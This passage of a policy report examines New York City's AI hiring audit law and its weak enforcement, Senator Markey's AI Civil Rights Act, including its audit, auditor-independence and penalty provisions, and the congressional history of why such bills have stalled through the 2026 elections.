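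Other problems came from the city's rules. When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares how many in each group score above the median, although an employer might interview only the top quarter. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies. When real data is too scarce, auditors can use test data, and in at least one case the test scores came from a random number generator.

The city did little to catch these problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right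 department.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits. Enforcement may now improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a larger budget, more staff, and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, and it has made algorithmic decisions a priority.

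Markey's bill would correct some of New York's mistakes. The FTC's database would save researchers from having to search for audits, and the ten-year retention rule would stop companies from discarding old ones, as some New York employers did by overwriting them. An employer's auditor would have to study how that employer uses the tool, and the employer would have to act on the findings. But the bill doesn't require companies to collect data on race or to calculate how much the missing data could change the result. If the data is unavailable, a developer only has to describe what it did instead.

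### Can companies avoid a serious audit?

A company would decide for itself whether harm was plausible, and therefore whether it needed an auditor. New York employers have similar discretion, because the city's law covers only tools that outweigh every other factor in the decision or overrule human judgment. When employers decide whether the law applies to them, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, a result that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance."

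The bill leaves less room for this. It covers tools that merely assist a decision, and a company that skipped the audit would have to file its reasons with the FTC, which could use a careless explanation as evidence against it. However, someone at the FTC would have to read these filings, which would come from nearly every industry. New York officials missed most of the problems at just 32 companies.

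Companies would also have a strong incentive to find no plausible harm, because a full audit is expensive and rejected applicants could use its findings in court. The bill says that testing for bias is not discrimination, but it doesn't keep the results confidential. Congress could remove the incentive by requiring an outside audit of every hiring, lending and tenant-screening tool. This would cost more, but it would be better than letting companies decide whether they need one.

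The company would also choose and pay its auditor. The bill excludes anyone who helped build or use the tool, works for the company or has a financial interest in it beyond the fee. The 2024 version excluded all of the company's contractors, which, read literally, would have disqualified almost any auditor it hired. The 2025 version fixes that and also excludes people who can reasonably expect a future financial interest. A company could still look for a lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found one New York auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes with data missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no case where it had published a failure.

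Supporters can reply that companies pay their financial auditors too, but a federally supervised board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and the bill creates nothing similar for algorithm auditors. The bill's best safeguard is its requirement that companies take reasonable measures to give auditors all the necessary information. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that New York had failed to create an effective auditing system, and auditors described trouble getting the data they needed.

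### Government agencies

The bill's list of consequential actions includes policing, bail and public benefits, but its requirements would mostly not apply to the agencies that make these decisions. The 2025 version defines a deployer as a person who uses an algorithm for a "commercial act", which a police department generally doesn't do. The 2024 definition had no such limit, but it also applied only to a "person", and courts usually presume that word does not include the government.

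The 2025 version partly compensates by covering developers that build algorithms for government use. A company that sold crime-prediction software to a city would need to evaluate it, and people could sue that company over discrimination. But the annual impact assessment, the short notice and the human appeal are deployers' duties, so the city probably wouldn't have to provide any of them. The bill probably wouldn't cover an algorithm that an agency built itself, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs' health score. The Constitution and other civil rights laws would still apply to these agencies but don't generally require outside audits.

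### Cost

There is little evidence on what the audits would cost. The auditing company Eticas.ai writes in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that the software it sells can perform New York's audits for a fraction of the price of manual ones. But New York's audits mostly consist of calculating ratios. Markey's bill would require a much broader review, which would be harder to automate.

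The audits could also duplicate work. If 500 employers bought the same hiring tool and each found harm plausible, the bill would require 500 audits in addition to the developer's. Employers could save money by hiring the developer's auditor, which the bill appears to allow, and the developer would have to share its own evaluation on reasonable request. But each audit would still have to examine how that particular employer uses the tool.

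The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law answers that civil rights laws didn't destroy the housing or job markets, and that companies' internal checks aren't enough. The historical comparison is a good defense of the ban but a weaker one of the audits, because the older laws did not generally require employers to hire an outside evaluator before using a new hiring method.

Small employers would have the most reason to worry. For a company with $5 million in revenue, 4 percent is $200,000, so the state penalty would instead be $15,000 per violation. The same 120 violations would cost it $1.8 million, or 36 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 4 percent for the larger employer. Exempting small businesses would leave their applicants unprotected, but Congress could keep the ban and cap the penalty at a share of revenue.

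## Why has Congress passed neither bill?

No committee is known to have voted on any version of either bill, and all the known sponsors are Democrats. Republican opposition is the main obstacle today, but the platform bill also stalled while Democrats controlled both chambers. Leaders in both parties wanted at the time to address discriminatory algorithms in a general privacy law, but they never agreed on one. Since 2025, Republicans have concentrated on stopping states from regulating AI, an effort the Leadership Conference opposes.

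### The record

| Version | Introduced | Sponsors | Committee | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bill, S. 1896 | May 27, 2021 | 4 Democrats | Senate Commerce | Referral to committee |
| Platform bill, H.R. 3611 | May 28, 2021 | 12 Democrats | House Energy and Commerce | Subcommittee hearing, December 9, 2021 |
| Platform bill, S. 2325 | July 13, 2023 | 3 Democrats | Senate Commerce | Referral to committee |
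| Platform bill, H.R. 4624 | July 13, 2023 | 14 Democrats | House Energy and Commerce | Referral to subcommittee, July 14, 2023 |
| AI Civil Rights Act, S. 5152 | September 24, 2024 | Led by Markey | Senate Commerce | Referral to committee |
| AI Civil Rights Act, S. 3308 | December 2, 2025 | 5 Democrats | Senate Commerce | Referral to committee |
| AI Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356 | December 2, 2025 | Led by Clarke | House Energy and Commerce; House Oversight | Referral to committees |

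Other versions may also have had hearings. The figures for the 2023 Senate bill come from LegiScan's *US SB2325* (2023), a page on a legislation-tracking site whose history of H.R. 3611 omits the 2021 hearing. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that no hearing took place, although the site would normally list a committee's approval of a bill.

Markey's four cosponsors on the current Senate bill are Cory Booker, Jeff Merkley, Elizabeth Warren and Mazie Hirono, according to the U.S. Congress. By early September 2026, neither chamber had recorded any action on the bill since the day Markey and Clarke introduced it. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

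### The 2021 hearing

The platform bill had its best opportunity in its first year. Democrats held the House, and three of the bill's 12 House sponsors sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. One of the committee's subcommittees discussed it along with six other bills, including two Republican bills about apps with ties to China. Jonathan Greenblatt, the head of the Anti-Defamation League, applauded the bill and testified that protection from discriminatory AI was "long overdue" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, 2024). His organization was not among the 13 endorsers Markey had named that May.

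The two senior Republicans objected mainly to passing separate bills. Gus Bilirakis of Florida hoped that the seven bills were "a precursor, and not a substitute" for a national law on privacy and data security. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington warned that they would create conflicting rules about data, which would hurt small businesses and make the largest technology companies more powerful. In their opening statements, neither argued against the ban on discrimination itself. Rodgers also wanted to hold platforms liable for censoring legal speech, while Markey's bill addressed unequal treatment.

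The Leadership Conference also wanted a general privacy law. Nine days before the hearing, it wrote to the leaders of the same committee about a separate hearing on Section 230. Its *Statement to House Energy and Commerce Committee on Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021) asked Congress for a law that would prohibit discriminatory uses of personal data and make automated decisions fairer and more transparent. It also asked Congress to press technology companies to commission independent civil rights audits. It did not mention the platform bill, although Matsui's version was before the committee.

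In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have banned discriminatory uses of data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. In return, it would have overridden many state privacy laws. It never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's protections, and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement too weak.

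The committee's vote is the best evidence that many Republicans would accept civil rights rules for algorithms as part of a larger bargain. It also shows that Democrats share the blame for the lack of a federal law, because they led both committees and some of their leaders opposed the compromise.

### The privacy bill of 2024

Cantwell and Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. By then Republicans controlled the House, and Rodgers chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. The first draft would have banned discriminatory uses of data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. A House subcommittee approved the bill in May. In June, a week before the full committee was due to vote, a new draft removed both provisions.

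For this reason, the Leadership Conference and 55 other organizations asked House leaders to postpone the vote. They wanted a privacy law, but a national law without these protections could have been worse for them than no law, because it would also have overridden state privacy laws. Congress might then have considered the subject settled.

Rodgers canceled the committee's meeting on June 27, shortly before it was due to start. The House's Republican leaders also opposed the bill and objected to letting individuals sue, so the coalition's letter probably wasn't the main reason for the cancellation. Removing the civil rights provisions had reduced the bill's support on the left without winning over those leaders. Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act three months later, when Congress was no longer likely to pass the same protections in a privacy law.

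### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. The moratorium would probably have blocked New York City's audit requirement for hiring software. The bill included no federal rules against algorithmic discrimination in exchange, so it was much worse for civil rights groups than the 2022 privacy bill.

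Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to end debate. Senate rules require provisions in a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

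Opposition to limiting state laws is weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the deal had collapsed. Republican leaders then considered adding a similar provision to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. On December 11, nine days after Markey reintroduced his bill, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also threatened some states' broadband funding and called on Congress to pass a national standard. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to do so.

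In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Trahan's involvement shows that some Democrats will now negotiate over preemption.

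Supporters of preemption argue that AI systems cross state borders and that a company can't reasonably build 50 versions of a product. In the December order, Trump argued that complying with different state laws is hardest for start-ups, which can't afford large legal departments. The strictest state could also set the rules for everyone, because a company may find it cheapest to follow that state's law everywhere. Bilirakis made a more consumer-friendly version of the argument in 2021, saying that Americans should have the same data protections wherever they live.

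The Leadership Conference asked for "a national standard" in August 2026, as Wiley did when she endorsed Markey's bill. The coalition opposed the 2025 moratorium because states would have lost their power to protect people from AI with no federal substitute. That argument is strong against a moratorium alone, but weaker against a bill like the one from 2022, which combined preemption with federal civil rights rules. The coalition would then have to decide how much state law it was willing to give up.

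### The argument against disparate impact

A national standard like the one Markey proposes would also face the objection that disparate impact liability encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Opponents argue that a company that can be sued over unequal results may protect itself by adjusting those results according to race. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the disparate impact rules in federal employment law "place a racial thumb on the scales."

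Trump made this argument government policy in April 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. His December order applied it to AI, arguing that Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

Scalia was writing about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case that illustrates the problem. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city said it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued instead, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them by race.

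A company could face the same dilemma under the AI Civil Rights Act, which bans both kinds of discrimination. The pressure might be greater than under current employment law, because the bill's test is stricter.

However, the Court also said in *Ricci* that employers may consider fairness to every group while designing a test. Markey's bill would require companies to evaluate an algorithm at that stage, before anyone has received a result that could be taken away. For instance, the employer in the earlier hiring example could stop penalizing breaks in employment. It would need data on race to discover the problem, but it could score résumés without considering any applicant's race.

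The coalition replies that civil rights protections "help everyone." In August 2026 it gave the example of two people with the same financial outlook, who should pay the same for a home loan. Most critics of disparate impact would agree, since the example concerns treating similar people alike. The two sides disagree about applicants whose financial records differ. If Black applicants have lower savings on average, a lender that considers savings will reject more of them, but it may also predict defaults more accurately. Markey's bill would require the lender to justify using savings. Supporters consider that reasonable, while opponents think a lender shouldn't have to justify a neutral rule.

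### The August 2026 markup

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a markup, a meeting where a committee amends bills and votes on them. It considered several technology bills that would increase privacy protections for people under 18, but not the AI Civil Rights Act, which had been waiting in the committee for eight months. Cruz, as chairman, had the most influence over which bills the committee took up.

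The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed some action on privacy but called the meeting "a missed opportunity" and accused Cruz and other members of ignoring their constituents. It complained that the bills would do nothing about how AI uses people's data, whatever their age. It asked for a binding law with transparency requirements and protections against bias, but did not mention Markey's bill by name.

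The coalition cited a poll by its own Center for Civil Rights and Technology to show what constituents wanted. In it, 75 percent of respondents supported making companies prove that the AI they use in decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Support was 81 percent among those who believed AI would help them. The coalition reported strong support in both parties.

The higher figure among optimists suggests that general hostility to AI doesn't explain the result. If half the respondents were optimists, support among the rest would have been about 69 percent. But in its August statement, the coalition didn't give the number of respondents, the dates, the polling firm or the exact wording of the question. People also tend to agree with a requirement when a pollster doesn't mention its costs. The poll is reasonable evidence that the idea is popular, but much weaker evidence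 that voters would support the bill's lawsuits and penalties or would punish a senator who opposed them.

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Markey won another six-year term with 63 percent of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*, 2026). He can therefore reintroduce the AI Civil Rights Act in a Senate where Democrats will lead the committees.

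Cantwell is the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, so she would be the natural choice to chair it again. In October she released principles for AI legislation, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A hearing on Markey's bill is much more likely under a Democratic chair than it was under Cruz. But Cantwell chaired the committee when it received the platform bill in 2021 and 2023 and the first AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, and none of them made it out of committee.

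Democrats now have many other concerns about AI. Democrats argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), but discrimination isn't prominent in their leaders' plans. In a letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to commit to AI legislation. He raised outside evaluations, cyberattacks, biological risks, competition and a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also worried about entry-level jobs, energy bills and water, but did not mention discrimination or civil rights.

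Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the position, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Markey could try to add tests for bias to a bill like that, but it would reach fewer companies than his own bill because most employers, landlords and banks that use algorithms don't develop leading AI models.

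Even with their leaders' full support, Democrats couldn't pass the bill alone under the Senate's current rules. Hickenlooper wrote that they could hold as many as 56 seats, which would leave them four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. If the bill did pass, Trump could veto it, and given his orders on disparate impact, he probably would. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Without those votes, the bill's ban on disparate impact is unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029.
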